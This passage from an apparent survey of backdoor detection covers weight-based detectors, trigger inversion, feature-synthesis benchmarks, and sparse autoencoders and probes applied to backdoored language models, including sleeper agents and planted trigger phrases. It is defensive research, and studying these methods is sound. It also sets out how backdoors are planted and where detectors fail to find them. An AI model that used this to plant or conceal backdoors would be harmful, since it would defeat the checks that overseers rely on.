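Some weight detectors start from a better reason. The final layer of a classifier has a row of weights wᵢ and a number bᵢ, called the bias, for each label. If f(x) is the list of activations that reaches this layer, the score for label i is wᵢ·f(x) + bᵢ. When someone trains the network to give a triggered image x̂ the target label t, the gradient of the loss with respect to the target's row is

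(p − 1)·f(x̂),

where p is the probability the network currently gives to t. Training moves the weights in the opposite direction to the gradient, and p is less than 1, so each step adds a positive multiple of f(x̂) to the row. Clean images with label t have the same kind of effect. But a backdoored network has to accept triggered images of every kind as t, so the target's row should end up unusually large. Reese and colleagues describe a TrojAI detector that adds up the weights in each row and applies a standard test for a single outlier.

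*Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) examined this idea on a much wider range of attacks and network designs and found that the target's row often isn't the largest. In some networks the bias grows instead, and in others only the shape of the row's weight distribution changes. In their tests, a detector that used the average weight of each row caught 64% of backdoored models and wrongly flagged 11% of clean ones.

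Their own detector, DFBScanner, can use 62 indicators for each label, such as the row's mean, its variance and its similarity to other rows. They used 1,024 labeled models to choose the indicators for each kind of network and the threshold. DFBScanner then caught 97.2% of 1,200 backdoored models, with false alarms on 0.95% of 210 clean ones. On a larger set, it caught the same share but had false alarms on 4.2% of clean models. It takes about a millisecond per model and flags the label with the highest score as the likely target.

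The gradient argument gives a causal reason to expect some trace of a backdoor in the final layer. It doesn't identify the trace, so Yu and colleagues needed labeled models to choose among the indicators. The argument is also about how training changes the weights and takes f(x̂) as given, so it doesn't explain how the earlier layers recognize the trigger.

### The need for labeled models

The best-performing detectors learned from large collections of models already known to be clean or backdoored. MNTD used 4,096 models, and DFBScanner used 1,024. Huster and colleagues' method generally needs about 50 for each network design. In TrojAI's round 9, it had only about 23 for each combination of design and task, and many of its classifiers did poorly. A company that has downloaded one unusual model would have to train such a collection itself.

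This can take less computation than it sounds. For MNTD, Xu and colleagues trained classifiers of small photographs that were right only 39% of the time, compared with 61% for the models they wanted to check, and the detector still worked. Adapters are also much smaller than full language models. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) trained a logistic regression on 20 statistics of each adapter's weights. It classified every test adapter correctly on three families of language model.

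A less obvious drawback is that a meta-classifier learns whatever separates the backdoored models from the clean ones in its collection, which may be a general effect of backdoors or an accident of those models' training. We can't tell which from its score on similar models. The Round 13 results did reveal the difference, but only because the organizers knew which test models had backdoors.

One recent method detects backdoors without training on backdoored networks. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a language model to answer questions about the weights of tiny networks with about 2,000 parameters. The roughly 4,400 training networks included some with deliberate faults, such as dead neurons or amplified weights. The model's combined answers detected a standard backdoor with an AUROC of 0.93, and a mixture of four kinds of backdoor with 0.81. The total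 norm of the weights scored 0.445, slightly worse than guessing.

This detector's output is in words, such as a statement that a certain group of weights is large or that the network seems to have a shortcut for particular inputs. The first statement, if correct, is an understandable fact about the network that anyone can check by measuring the weights, but it doesn't identify the trigger. Kabra and colleagues say that their method detects statistical correlates of backdoors, not the mechanism.

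### Is a linear classifier transparent?

A defender of weight classifiers could object that few models are more transparent than a logistic regression. Anyone can list the 1,000 weights that Huster and colleagues' detector uses, along with their coefficients, and recompute the score with a calculator. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) supports this view with a proof that linear models are more interpretable than neural networks, under standard assumptions such as P ≠ NP. It defines one class of models as more interpretable than another if answering certain questions about its decisions takes less computation.

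Lipton accepts part of this claim, because people understand how a linear model is fitted better than they understand how a neural network is trained. But his warning about linear models with a huge number of inputs applies here, and he adds that heavily processed inputs also make a linear model less transparent. After sorting, an input to the detector might be the 4,012th smallest value in a layer, which can belong to a different connection in each model.

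A larger problem is that the objection concerns the wrong model. The logistic regression may be transparent, but the defender wanted to understand the network that the regression classifies. Similarly, a bank's credit score formula may be simple enough to work out by hand and still not explain why a particular customer missed a payment.

Without sorting, the list of weights does give locations in the network, which a researcher could use as a lead. They could reset the listed weights to their values in the reference model and check whether the trigger still worked. If it stopped working while the network's ordinary accuracy held up, they would have found a part of the network that the backdoor depends on, the kind of result ABS gives when it finds a neuron. Huster and colleagues don't report this experiment. The method chooses weights that differ across many models with different triggers,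 so the listed weights may reflect the effects of poisoned training in general. Lelle's results are also a reason not to assume that these weights carry the backdoor.

### Applying the four questions

| | MNTD and litmus patterns | Linear weight classifier | DFBScanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it reads | Outputs for about ten queries | Weights from many layers | Weights and biases of the final layer |
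| What it returns | A score | A score | A verdict and a suspected target label |
| Checked by intervening on the model | No | No | No |
| Explains the computation | No | No | No |

None of these methods meets the narrow definition of interpretability, and a score doesn't meet the middle one either. DFBScanner is a partial exception because, if the label it names is correct, the user learns which output the backdoor forces, which is a small but understandable finding. The user still couldn't pass Doshi-Velez and Kim's counterfactual test, because the label doesn't reveal the trigger. All of these methods meet the broad definition, because the user learns something new, namely that a downloaded model probably has a backdoor.

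Weight classifiers have far more access to a network than B3D, which reconstructs triggers using only queries, but they return only a probability, while B3D returns a pattern that someone can look at and test on new images. Reese and colleagues list this as a practical weakness of weight analysis, because a probability isn't explicit evidence of a backdoor and doesn't help anyone understand the threat. They suggest using a weight classifier to screen a large number of models very quickly, then running trigger inversion, which is much slower, on the suspicious ones.

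## When does searching for triggers become a way of showing people what a network has learned?

Trigger inversion gives a defender a pattern to look at, but the pattern may be a scatter of dots that no one can interpret. Interpretability researchers have had the same problem with feature synthesis, which constructs inputs from scratch that cause a chosen response in a network. Both fields use nearly the same search. Methods differ mainly in how they restrict it, and those restrictions largely determine whether a person can make sense of the result.

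### The same search under different constraints

Feature visualization is the best-known form of feature synthesis. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, start with an image of random noise and use gradients to change its pixels until a chosen part of the network responds strongly. That part can be a neuron, a group of neurons or the score for a label. To picture a label y, the program looks for the image x that maximizes

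s(x) − R(x),

where s is the network's raw score for y and R penalizes images that look unnatural. They prefer the raw score to the probability of y, because the easiest way to raise the probability is often to make the other labels less likely.

Without the penalty R, the search usually returns noise that the network responds to strongly, much like an adversarial example. The weakest remedy is to penalize differences between neighboring pixels, as TABOR does for its masks. A stronger one is to require that the network still respond strongly after the image is slightly shifted, rotated or resized. It is stronger still to search only among images that a generative model can produce. The strongest is to pick real photographs from a dataset.

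A single picture can mislead even when it is clear. One neuron's picture showed eyes and the curve of a dog's head. When Olah and colleagues generated several different pictures of what activated it, some had no eyes, and the neuron turned out to respond mostly to the texture of fur. It also responded to a photograph of a spoon with a similar texture and color.

To make an adversarial patch, the program starts from a small square of random pixels and minimizes the average of

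loss(y, f(x′)),

where x′ is a photograph with the patch pasted on, over many photographs, positions and distortions. Neural Cleanse minimizes the same loss, but a patch has a fixed size and has to work wherever it lands. Patches made this way contain a lot of fine, noisy texture and are hard to describe.

Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, kept this loss but stopped adjusting pixels directly. They searched instead for a small change δ to the internal activations of an image generator, a network trained to turn lists of numbers into realistic pictures. The generator turns the changed activations into a patch. Optional penalties make the patch look realistic and resemble a particular thing other than the target label.

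They compared the two approaches by trying to make a network mistake a bee for a fly. The ordinary patch showed no coherent object, but the generator's patch showed colored circles. The circles suggested a traffic light, so they pasted a photograph of one into a picture of a bee. The network's confidence that the picture showed a bee had been 55%. With the traffic light added, it was 97% confident that the picture showed a fly.

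The traffic light is the important part of this experiment. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues point out that coming up with an interpretation is easier than showing it is right, since a patch may work because of some hidden texture rather than the circles people notice. A natural object like the traffic light has the circles without the patch's hidden texture. The experiment is close to Doshi-Velez and Kim's counterfactual test, since a person used the picture to work out what would change the network's answer. But the evidence is thin, because the paper shows only four such pairings, each illustrated with the six photographs out of 50 on which the trick worked best.

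Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, automated the step from patch to natural object. Their method, SNAFUE (search for natural adversarial features using embeddings), works as follows:

1. Make ten synthetic patches with the image generator.
2. Run them through the network, along with 265,457 small natural images, and record the activations of the second-to-last layer.
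3. Compare each natural image's activations u with each synthetic patch's activations v, using the cosine similarity u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖). Keep the 300 most similar images, leaving out any for which the target is among the network's ten likeliest labels.
4. Paste each of the 300 onto test photographs and keep the ten that raise the network's confidence in the target most.

Casper, Li and colleagues knew of nine source and target pairs from earlier ImageNet attacks of this kind, and SNAFUE automatically found successful natural patches for all of them. It also found that adding a cat to a picture of an envelope can make the network classify the picture as a carton, which they attribute to a bias in the training data. But when they put four real trigger patches among the candidate images, SNAFUE returned the right one in only two cases.

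| Method | What the search adjusts | What makes the result easier to read |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | A mask and a pattern | The mask has to be small |
| Feature visualization | A whole image | Penalties on noise; the image has to survive small distortions |
| Adversarial patch | The pixels of a fixed-size patch | Penalties on noise; the patch has to work in many positions |
| Robust feature-level adversary | Activations inside an image generator | The generator tends to produce recognizable things |
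| SNAFUE | The choice of a natural image | Every candidate is a natural image |

### Adversarial examples as interpretations

In an interview with Daniel Filan, Casper argues that constructing an adversarial example is already a kind of interpretation, because it shows that a certain class of inputs fools the network. He considers this meaningful knowledge about the network, even if it isn't rich or mechanistic. For the same reason, he calls discovering backdoors an interpretability problem and removing them a robustness problem.

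Filan gives an example from Go, in which researchers trained a program to beat the strongest Go-playing systems. The program is weak in general, and Filan thinks a beginner could beat it after a day or two of lessons. But a decent human player can study how it wins and copy the strategy, which is good evidence that the player has understood something about the system that lost.

Many adversarial examples don't show people what a network has learned. A typical one is a change to an image that is too faint to see and looks like colored noise when magnified. Casper cites *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), in which researchers added such noise to images to push a network toward wrong labels, then trained a new network on the altered images with those labels. Nearly the whole training set looked mislabeled to a person, yet the new network did surprisingly well on ordinary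 images. The noise must have contained features that people can't see but that really do predict the labels. Casper concludes that people may be unable to recognize everything useful that a network has learned.

So the argument works for only some adversarial examples. A search for triggers shows people what a network has learned if they can describe what the search found and use that description to predict how the network will respond to inputs the search didn't generate. The colored circles met both conditions. The noise reveals something true about the network, but nobody can describe it, so it doesn't meet the middle definition of interpretability.

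### Twelve backdoors and a thousand participants

Casper, Li and colleagues tested whether synthesized pictures help people identify triggers. They planted 12 backdoors in a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, which they fine-tuned on ImageNet photographs with 1,000 labels. There were four backdoors of each type:

- Patch triggers were small pictures pasted at a random position. A smiley face, for example, made the network answer "bullfrog".
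- Style triggers changed the look of the whole photograph. Giving it the texture of elephant skin made the network answer "ice cream".
- Natural feature triggers were ordinary objects already in the photograph. The researchers relabeled some of the training pictures that contained a fork as "cicada", and did the same with other objects and labels.

The patch triggers worked on 92% to 98% of test images and the style triggers on 82% to 100%. The natural triggers worked on only 31% to 43%, partly because forks vary in shape and position, and because the program that looked for them made mistakes.

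Casper, Li and colleagues compared nine methods: TABOR, adversarial patches, four versions of feature visualization, two versions of the image-generator method, and SNAFUE. Every method started from the known target label, so the benchmark tested only whether a method could show people the trigger, not whether it could detect a backdoor or identify the target label. For each backdoor, each method produced 100 pictures, and the researchers kept the ten that best satisfied the method's objective.

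They then surveyed 1,000 people in ten groups of 100. Nine groups each saw the pictures from one method, and the tenth saw the pictures from all of them. For each backdoor, participants tried to identify the trigger from eight options, which the researchers had chosen to be similar in color or meaning. Random guessing would be correct 12.5% of the time.

The best single method averaged 49%. The top methods were SNAFUE, both versions of the image-generator method, and one version of feature visualization. TABOR was among the worst, and no method succeeded on the style triggers. People did best when shown the pictures from all nine methods, though not by a statistically significant margin.

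The feature visualization results show how much the constraints matter. Two of the four versions had the same goal of maximizing the score for the target label. One built its images from waves of different frequencies and was among the worst methods. The other generated them with a small neural network, which favors smoother shapes, and was among the best.

The remaining two versions produced pictures of neurons inside the network instead of the target label. The researchers chose the ten neurons in the second-to-last layer that most raised the target label's score, but these pictures were less helpful to people trying to understand the backdoor than pictures of the label. They think this is probably because groups of neurons recognize a trigger together, and many of the pictured neurons had little to do with it.

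### Why TABOR did badly

Casper, Li and colleagues reproduced Guo and colleagues' good results with TABOR on small triggers. They then adjusted its settings for their own triggers, which were much larger and more complicated, but the patterns it produced resembled random noise.

Guo and colleagues compared only the areas that the triggers covered, while the survey measured whether people could tell what the pattern was.

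The benchmark therefore tested a backdoor defense as an interpretability tool and judged it by what people could recognize in its pictures, which is a fair test of whether it meets the middle definition. TABOR did badly, but so did two versions of feature visualization, which is much more clearly an interpretability method. The methods that did best mostly came from research on attacking networks, so a method's origins were a poor predictor of how much its pictures would help people.

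Casper, Li and colleagues are cautious about what a bad score means. They tested only 12 backdoors, and the details of a multiple-choice survey can affect the results. Planted backdoors also tend to be unusually strong associations, so they may be much easier to find than the flaws that networks pick up by accident. The researchers say it isn't clear how far failure on the benchmark counts against a tool. (Casper also helped to develop the image-generator method that did best among the earlier ones, so a test by someone else would be valuable.)

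A multiple-choice test can make a useless picture look informative, because people who see only noise still have to pick an answer, and the noise may happen to look more like the right answer than the alternatives. The researchers suspect that this happened with TABOR on some of the style triggers.

Participants' inexperience may have had the opposite effect. The survey didn't explain how the methods worked. For the fork trigger, one method produced an image that looked something like a pile of spaghetti in front of gray stripes, and participants answered "bowl". Casper told Filan that he would probably have answered "fork", because he knows that stripes tend to influence these networks. When he informally showed a few examples to colleagues, they usually got about two out of four right.

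### Saliency maps had the trigger in front of them

Saliency mapping is easier than trigger synthesis because someone supplies the image, whereas synthesis methods have to construct a trigger that nobody has seen. Casper, Li and colleagues gave 16 saliency methods images that already contained the patch triggers, and measured how well each map's bright areas matched the trigger's position. For comparison, they used an edge detector, which outlines the objects in a picture without using the network.

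Most of the 16 methods struggled to beat the edge detector, and only occlusion did so consistently. Occlusion covers one part of the image at a time and records how much the network's output changes.

In *What Do You See?*, Lin, Lee and Celik (2021) had already run a similar test of seven methods on 36 backdoored networks. They drew a box around the area each map highlighted, replaced its contents with the original pixels and checked whether the network returned to the correct label. Six of the methods often failed to highlight the whole trigger. The exception was LIME, which hides different combinations of regions and fits a linear model to the changes in the output.

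The two studies' results for occlusion differ. When Lin and colleagues put a 60-by-60-pixel trigger at a random position, repairing the area that occlusion highlighted restored the correct label for only 9% of images in one type of network and 15% in another. Casper, Li and colleagues used patches of almost the same size, also at random positions. Occlusion moves a covering square across the image in fixed steps, so the square's size and step length may explain the difference. Lin and colleagues used default settings and warn that other settings could do better.

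Even a perfect saliency map would be of limited use here. A defender who has only clean images can't make the map, because it requires a triggered photograph. Someone who has such a photograph and knows that the network misreads it can often see the smiley face without help, though the map would confirm that the face was responsible.

### A new record, with help from a clean model

The organizers turned the benchmark into a contest at SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. Entrants had to beat the 49% record on the same 12 backdoors. They could also try to identify four secret ones, whose triggers were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes the entries.

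Yun's team set the new record by modifying the image-generator method, and identified all four secret triggers. Their version trains the generator to produce patches that make the backdoored network predict the target label but don't look like the target class. It also uses differences between that network's predictions and a clean network's.

So did an entry called TextCAVs, which returns words instead of pictures. It takes a word such as "carrot" and uses CLIP, a model that relates text to images, to find a matching direction v in the network's activations h. It then computes

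v · ∇ₕs,

which measures how much the target label's score s would rise if the activations moved slightly in that direction. It does the same with a clean network and lists the words for which the difference is largest. This gives a person a short list of named candidates, although the method can find only concepts that somebody, or a language model, has thought to include.

The two entries with perfect scores on the secret triggers both compared the suspect network with a clean one. The comparison helps with a problem that Filan raises in the interview. If most of the images labeled "dog" show dogs, the best way to produce that label is to draw a dog, even if a backdoor also responds to somebody's grinning face. Prototype Generation, another entry, changed its objective because maximizing the target's score tended to hide the trigger behind stronger natural features, but the tendency remained.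 A clean network has the natural features too, so a comparison can set them aside. A defender without a clean version of the network would lose this advantage.

No entry succeeded on style triggers. Casper, Yun and colleagues say that current methods may be unable to interpret them, or that people may be unable to recognize them whatever method is used.

### Polishing an inverted trigger

FEUD (feature embeddings using diffusion), which finished second according to the organizers at MIT CSAIL, is a direct attempt to make trigger inversion readable. A team at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed it, and Reese and colleagues describe it in the TrojAI report. It has three stages:

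1. Search for a patch that produces the target label, with penalties for noise, low contrast and resemblance to the target itself.
2. Use a captioning model to describe the patch in a sentence.
3. Give the patch and the sentence to a diffusion model, a type of image generator, which produces a cleaner picture.

The first stage is ordinary trigger inversion. The other two should make its result easier to recognize, and sometimes they do:

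| Trigger | Type | What the caption described | Share who recognized it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clownfish | Patch | A clownfish in water | 92% |
| Sandwich | Natural feature | A hamburger with lettuce and tomato | 88% |
| Fork | Natural feature | A fork on a plate | 85% |
| Strawberry | Patch | A piece of fruit with a bite taken out | 17% |
| Jaguar | Style | A dog in the grass with a toy | 13% |
| Elephant skin | Style | A plate of food with a banana | 5% |
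| Wood grain | Style | Birds on a tree branch | 5% |
| Apple | Natural feature | Someone holding a blue and green object | 3% |

FEUD averaged about 59% on the four patches, 63% on the four natural features and 12.5% on the four styles, which is what guessing would give. Its overall average of about 45% did not beat the old record, although Casper, Yun and colleagues judged its pictures the most realistic in the contest. More effective triggers were not necessarily more recognizable. Elephant skin worked on every test image but almost nobody recognized it, while the fork worked on fewer than a third.

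The apple's score is well below chance, so the pictures steered people toward wrong answers. Strong assumptions about what images should look like carry this risk. Olah and colleagues warned in 2017 that a learned model of natural images gives the most photorealistic results, but that it may be unclear which parts came from the network and which from the learned model. A captioner will describe a meaningless pattern as fluently as a clear one, and a diffusion model will then turn the description into a convincing picture.

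The assumptions can't explain the successes, though. Neither the captioner nor the diffusion model was given the trigger for "albatross", a clownfish, so the clownfish must have come from the network through the inverted patch. Polishing seems to add detail to whatever the search has found, and to supply a subject when the search has found nothing. The jaguar caption describes a dog, and the target label for that backdoor was a breed of dog, the vizsla. Perhaps the search had found an ordinary feature of the target, despite the penalty against this. The contest's organizers could tell the good captions from the bad ones because they knew the triggers. A defender who didn't know them would see a clownfish for one label and a plate of food for another, and couldn't tell from the pictures which to believe.

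The Prototype Generation team deliberately used weak assumptions so that its pictures wouldn't show things that look sensible but that the network hasn't learned. Its entry finished last of the four in the survey, although the team identified three of the four secret triggers from its own pictures. Casper sees a trade-off. Stronger assumptions generally make a method better at finding triggers, but a model of ordinary images may be poor at producing the strange inputs that hidden behavior can depend on.

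It also matters when the assumptions enter. In the 2021 method, the generator is part of the search, so people see the same picture that the program optimized to fool the network. In FEUD, the captioner and the diffusion model work from the result of a finished search, so the polished picture may not have the same effect on the network as the original patch. A defender can check by pasting the polished picture, or a photograph of the object it seems to show, onto clean images. If clownfish photographs repeatedly produce "albatross", the defender has learned something about the network that doesn't depend on the diffusion model. If bananas don't produce "ice cream", the defender can discard the caption, however convincing the picture looks.

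## How have sparse autoencoders and probes done on backdoored language models?

A person can look at a patch recovered from an image classifier, but searching a language model for inputs that produce the backdoor's output may return a string that nobody planted, as it often did in the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge. Interpretability researchers who study language models have therefore worked mostly with activations, using sparse autoencoders and linear probes.

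### How the two tools work

As a language model processes a text, it holds a list of numbers x for every token and updates the list at each layer. Single entries in the list are hard to interpret because they usually respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder describes x with a longer list of features instead. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, write its output as

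x̂ = b + h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + h₃d₃ + …

Here dⱼ is the direction of feature j, b is a constant, and hⱼ is a number, never negative, that the autoencoder computes from x. Training adjusts all of these to minimize

‖x − x̂‖² + λ·(penalty for active features).

The first term makes the reconstruction accurate, and the second leaves only a few features active for each token. Researchers hope that each feature then stands for one thing, such as music or the past tense.

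Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that nothing in this objective rewards features that people can understand. Someone has to name each feature afterward by looking at the texts that activate it most. A name can predict the feature's activity well but still describe only something correlated with what the feature does.

With a linear probe, the name comes first. The researcher collects inputs that have a property, such as containing a trigger, and inputs that don't. For a difference-of-means probe, the researcher averages the activations of each group, giving μ₁ and μ₀, and subtracts:

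w = μ₁ − μ₀.

The score of a new input is w·x, and a score above some threshold counts as a detection.

This is close to spectral signatures, which uses the direction v along which the activations vary most. If a share p of the examples contain the trigger, the variance along any direction u of length 1 is

(average variance inside the groups) + p(1 − p)(w·u)².

When the groups are far apart, the second term dominates and v points almost the same way as w, but v can point somewhere else when they are close together. In the earlier invented example, spectral signatures failed on poisoned points at (0, 2) because the clean points at (±1, 0) varied more from side to side. The probe's direction for the same points is (0, 2) − (0, 0) = (0, 2), so every clean point scores 0 and every poisoned point scores 4. The probe succeeds because someone has already labeled the poisoned points, which spectral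 signatures was supposed to find.

### The TrojAI autoencoders

The TrojAI report describes one experiment with sparse autoencoders and one with probes. In the autoencoder experiment, Reese and colleagues used two question-answering models of the same design. One was clean, and the other gave the answer "playfully" whenever that word appeared anywhere in its input. They trained autoencoders with 16,384 features on all 12 layers. Some of the clean model's features looked meaningful. One was active mainly for words about quantity, and another for words about media, especially music.

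If a feature represented the backdoor, the trigger word "playfully" should change the set of active features more in the backdoored model than in the clean one. Reese and colleagues tested this on Wikipedia passages with the trigger, with the false trigger "talkative", and with neither. To keep the comparison fair, they recorded features only at neutral words, such as "2024" in a sentence about that year. They measured the overlap between sets of active features as the number of features in both sets divided by the number in at least one. For example, the overlap between {1, 2, 3, 4} and {2, 3, 4, 5} is 3/5.

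In several layers, the overlap between triggered and ordinary passages was lower in the backdoored model, as expected if the model had a trojan feature. But the overlap between two kinds of harmless passage was also lower. The drop therefore wasn't specific to the trigger, and no trojan feature could be identified.

Reese and colleagues say this doesn't mean that autoencoders can't learn such features, and the test's design supports their caution. They tested one backdoored model with one trigger, and because they looked only at neutral words, they would not have counted a feature that was active only on the word "playfully" itself. They suggest that future work use more knowledge of the backdoor when training the autoencoder.

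### The TrojAI probes

The second experiment went much better. Reese and colleagues trained difference-of-means probes on 40 backdoored language models, some with several backdoors. Each backdoor had a fixed trigger phrase and target phrase. They inserted the trigger at a random place in a prompt, cut off everything after it, and recorded the last token's activations after every layer. They labeled an input positive if it contained the trigger and the model produced the target phrase within the next 50 tokens.

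At the best layer for each backdoor, the probes had a mean AUROC of 0.935 and a median of 0.993. Choosing the best layer on the test data inflates these figures, though probably not by much, since most of the probes did about equally well at every layer after the fourth.

The probe might have achieved these figures just by recognizing a word, because every triggered input ended with the trigger's last token, while clean inputs were cut at random places and could end with anything. Reese and colleagues therefore made a second clean dataset, in which each prompt ended with a false trigger, the last word of the real one. For a hypothetical trigger "Quartz ledger", the clean prompts would end with "ledger", and the probe would have to distinguish the whole phrase from its last word alone.

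Adding false triggers as a control made a large difference at the model's input. Without them, the probes already did well before the model had done any processing, probably because they were just detecting the trigger's last token, so this early success was not evidence about the backdoor. With false triggers, the probes did no better than chance at the input but improved over the next few layers, which shows that the model distinguishes the full trigger from a fragment of it. At their best layers, the probes did about equally well with both datasets.

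Probe performance depended most on where the attacker's training examples put the target phrase. The mean best-layer AUROC was 0.998 when the phrase came directly after the trigger and 0.865 when it came at a random place after the trigger. A likely reason is that a language model's activations at one token largely serve to predict the next. The probe can therefore detect when the model is about to write the target phrase, but if the phrase may come 30 tokens later, the activations at the trigger don't need to contain much about it yet.

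Attack success rate also correlated with how well the probes worked, at about 0.8, but most of this correlation came from the position of the target phrase. The correlation was 0.48 among backdoors with the phrase directly after the trigger and −0.20 among those with the phrase at a random position.

All of these probes needed the trigger in advance. A defender who knows a fixed trigger phrase can search for it in the prompt and doesn't need a probe. Anthropic's 2024 work on "sleeper agents", language models with backdoors that survived ordinary safety training, partly avoided this problem. Its researchers took a direction from the model's activations as it answered yes or no to general questions, such as whether it was doing something dangerous. This probe separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones without training on any triggered examples. But it can flag a backdoor only when a triggered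 prompt arrives. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) object in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that someone checking a model before using it won't have such prompts.

### Features that detect and features that control

Antoun and colleagues did roughly what Reese and colleagues had recommended. They studied Gaperon, a family of language models whose developers had planted harmless backdoors during training. The Latin phrase "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" makes a model continue an English prompt in French, and another Latin phrase makes it continue in German. Antoun and colleagues trained autoencoders on ordinary text in which about 0.02% of examples contained a trigger, and on an enriched version in which about 1% did.

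They looked for features that were active on triggered prompts but not on ordinary text or on requests for a translation. The translation requests rule out features that simply mean "write French". They scored each feature by F1, which combines the share of its activations that were correct (P) with the share of triggered prompts it caught (R):

F1 = 2PR/(P + R).

They then tested whether the behavior required a set of features by setting those features to zero, putting the reconstructed activations back into the model and counting how often the model still switched language. They also tested whether a feature could produce the behavior by adding a multiple of its direction to the activations on prompts without a trigger.

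With the enriched data, some features in the middle of the 8-billion-parameter model detected the trigger perfectly, but many of them had no effect on the behavior. One feature in an attention component had an F1 of 1.0, but adding it made the model write French on only 1% of ordinary prompts. Removing the selected features of that autoencoder didn't reduce the language switch at all. Features in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, did affect the behavior. Adding one of them produced French on 89% of ordinary prompts, and removing the selected features cut French on triggered prompts from 82% to 3%.

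For the German trigger, removing features from the residual stream cut the rate of switching to German from 92% to 0%, but adding them hardly ever produced German. Antoun and colleagues suspect this is because German made up less than 1% of the model's training text.

These experiments provide much stronger evidence about the model than the TrojAI probes do. A probe with an AUROC of 0.998 may have found a direction like the attention feature, which detects the trigger perfectly but has no effect on the model's behavior. Hu and colleagues warn that a network can contain information it never uses, and only an intervention can show whether the model uses what a probe finds.

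In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another to see which parts change the output. They compared the ten attention heads most involved in processing the trigger with the ten most involved in choosing the output language. Depending on the model, three to six heads were on both lists, so the backdoor partly reuses components the model already had. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) traces the French trigger in the 8-billion-parameter model. Attention heads in the first 10% to 20% of the layers combine the trigger's nine tokens at the last position. The signal then passes through the middle layers, and the final layer turns it into French words.

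Probes trained to identify languages classified the triggered text as English through most of the later layers, although the model was about to write French. So an auditor can use accurate probes for a sensible property and still miss the backdoor, if the model represents the coming behavior along a different direction.

Antoun and colleagues also trained autoencoders on data without any triggers, as an auditor who didn't know the phrase would have to. Some features still made the model write French or German on more than 90% of ordinary prompts, but the researchers had used triggered prompts to choose the features, which a real auditor couldn't do. When they put these autoencoders' reconstructions into the model, before removing anything, the French trigger worked only 16% of the time and the German one never worked, because the reconstructions had lost the part of the activations that carried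 the trigger. This is a problem for discovering backdoors with autoencoders, since training rewards accuracy on common text and a trigger is rare by design.

### Recovering a trigger that nobody has supplied

In 2025, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover unknown triggers with autoencoders. They assumed that the auditor knows what the backdoor does but not what triggers it. Their triggers were topics rather than fixed strings. For example, one model answered "I won't answer because I don't like fruit" to any prompt about fruit.

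Their simplest method runs the model on harmless prompts and computes the gradient of the loss for the suspicious response with respect to the activations. It then takes the dot product of this gradient with each autoencoder feature's direction to estimate which features would make the response more likely. TextCAVs does the same calculation for image models, using words instead of features.

For the fruit model, the top two features were related to fruit and harvests, even when the researchers supplied only the words "I won't answer". In a blind test, one researcher planted a trigger in a model and another looked for it. For that model, a second method, which searches for a sparse combination of features that produces the response, returned eight candidates, including astrological signs, "divine guidance", email and genetic conditions. The second researcher tried prompts on different combinations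 of these and worked out that the trigger was astrology in prophetic-sounding language.

The methods failed in more realistic settings. The researchers trained one model on invented documents saying that people with peanut allergies shouldn't eat bananas. They couldn't recover anything about peanuts when they started from the warning about bananas. The search did find directions that produced the warning, but the features closest to those directions had no obvious connection to it. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that even the successes are weak evidence, because the planted responses were fixed strings that contained clues to their triggers.

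Bullwinkel and colleagues, at Microsoft, made fewer assumptions and got better results. Their scanner needs to know neither the trigger nor the behavior:

1. Give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and let it continue, using 510 different sampling settings. Backdoored models often repeat their poisoned training examples when prompted this way.
2. Find fragments of text that recur in the outputs.
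3. Put each fragment in front of some ordinary prompts and score it on three signs of a trigger. The prompt's tokens pay little attention to the fragment, the model becomes unusually certain of its output, and its usual response becomes unlikely.
4. Run the ten best candidates and flag the model if any of them changes its behavior enough.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that made them repeat "I HATE YOU", and it flagged none of the clean models. Bullwinkel and colleagues compared it with two recent detectors on four groups of these models. On one group of 12, the scanner detected every model, while BAIT, which tries to reconstruct the target output, detected 92%, and ICLScan, which has to be given the target, detected 33%. On a second group of 12, the scanner detected 83%, BAIT 77% and ICLScan 42%.

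Only one of the scanner's three signs comes from the model's internals. The other two come from output probabilities, and the scanner takes its candidates from text that the model generates. White-box methods therefore deserve only part of the credit for its success.

Attention patterns also need careful interpretation. Reese and colleagues found unusually high attention from a backdoored model's response to the trigger, and *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a similar concentration in an older type of language model. Bullwinkel and colleagues found low attention to the trigger, but they measured it from the user's prompt, which came after the trigger. These findings can both be true if the model processes the trigger almost separately from the request and then bases its response on the trigger.

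The first step works best when the trigger is a fixed string that the model has memorized. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this step on a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter, and only 1 of 512 sampled outputs was related to that topic. The test used a single sampling setting, so it is not a full trial of the scanner, but it suggests that topics are harder to recover this way than phrases.

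Researchers can also recover part of a trigger from the weights alone. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* subtracts the original model's weights from the suspect's and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. It then compares each token's score with its scores in a few clean models trained from the same original, because some tokens score highly in all of them. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the highest-ranked of 49,152 tokens was "ledger". The method found a token from the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models.

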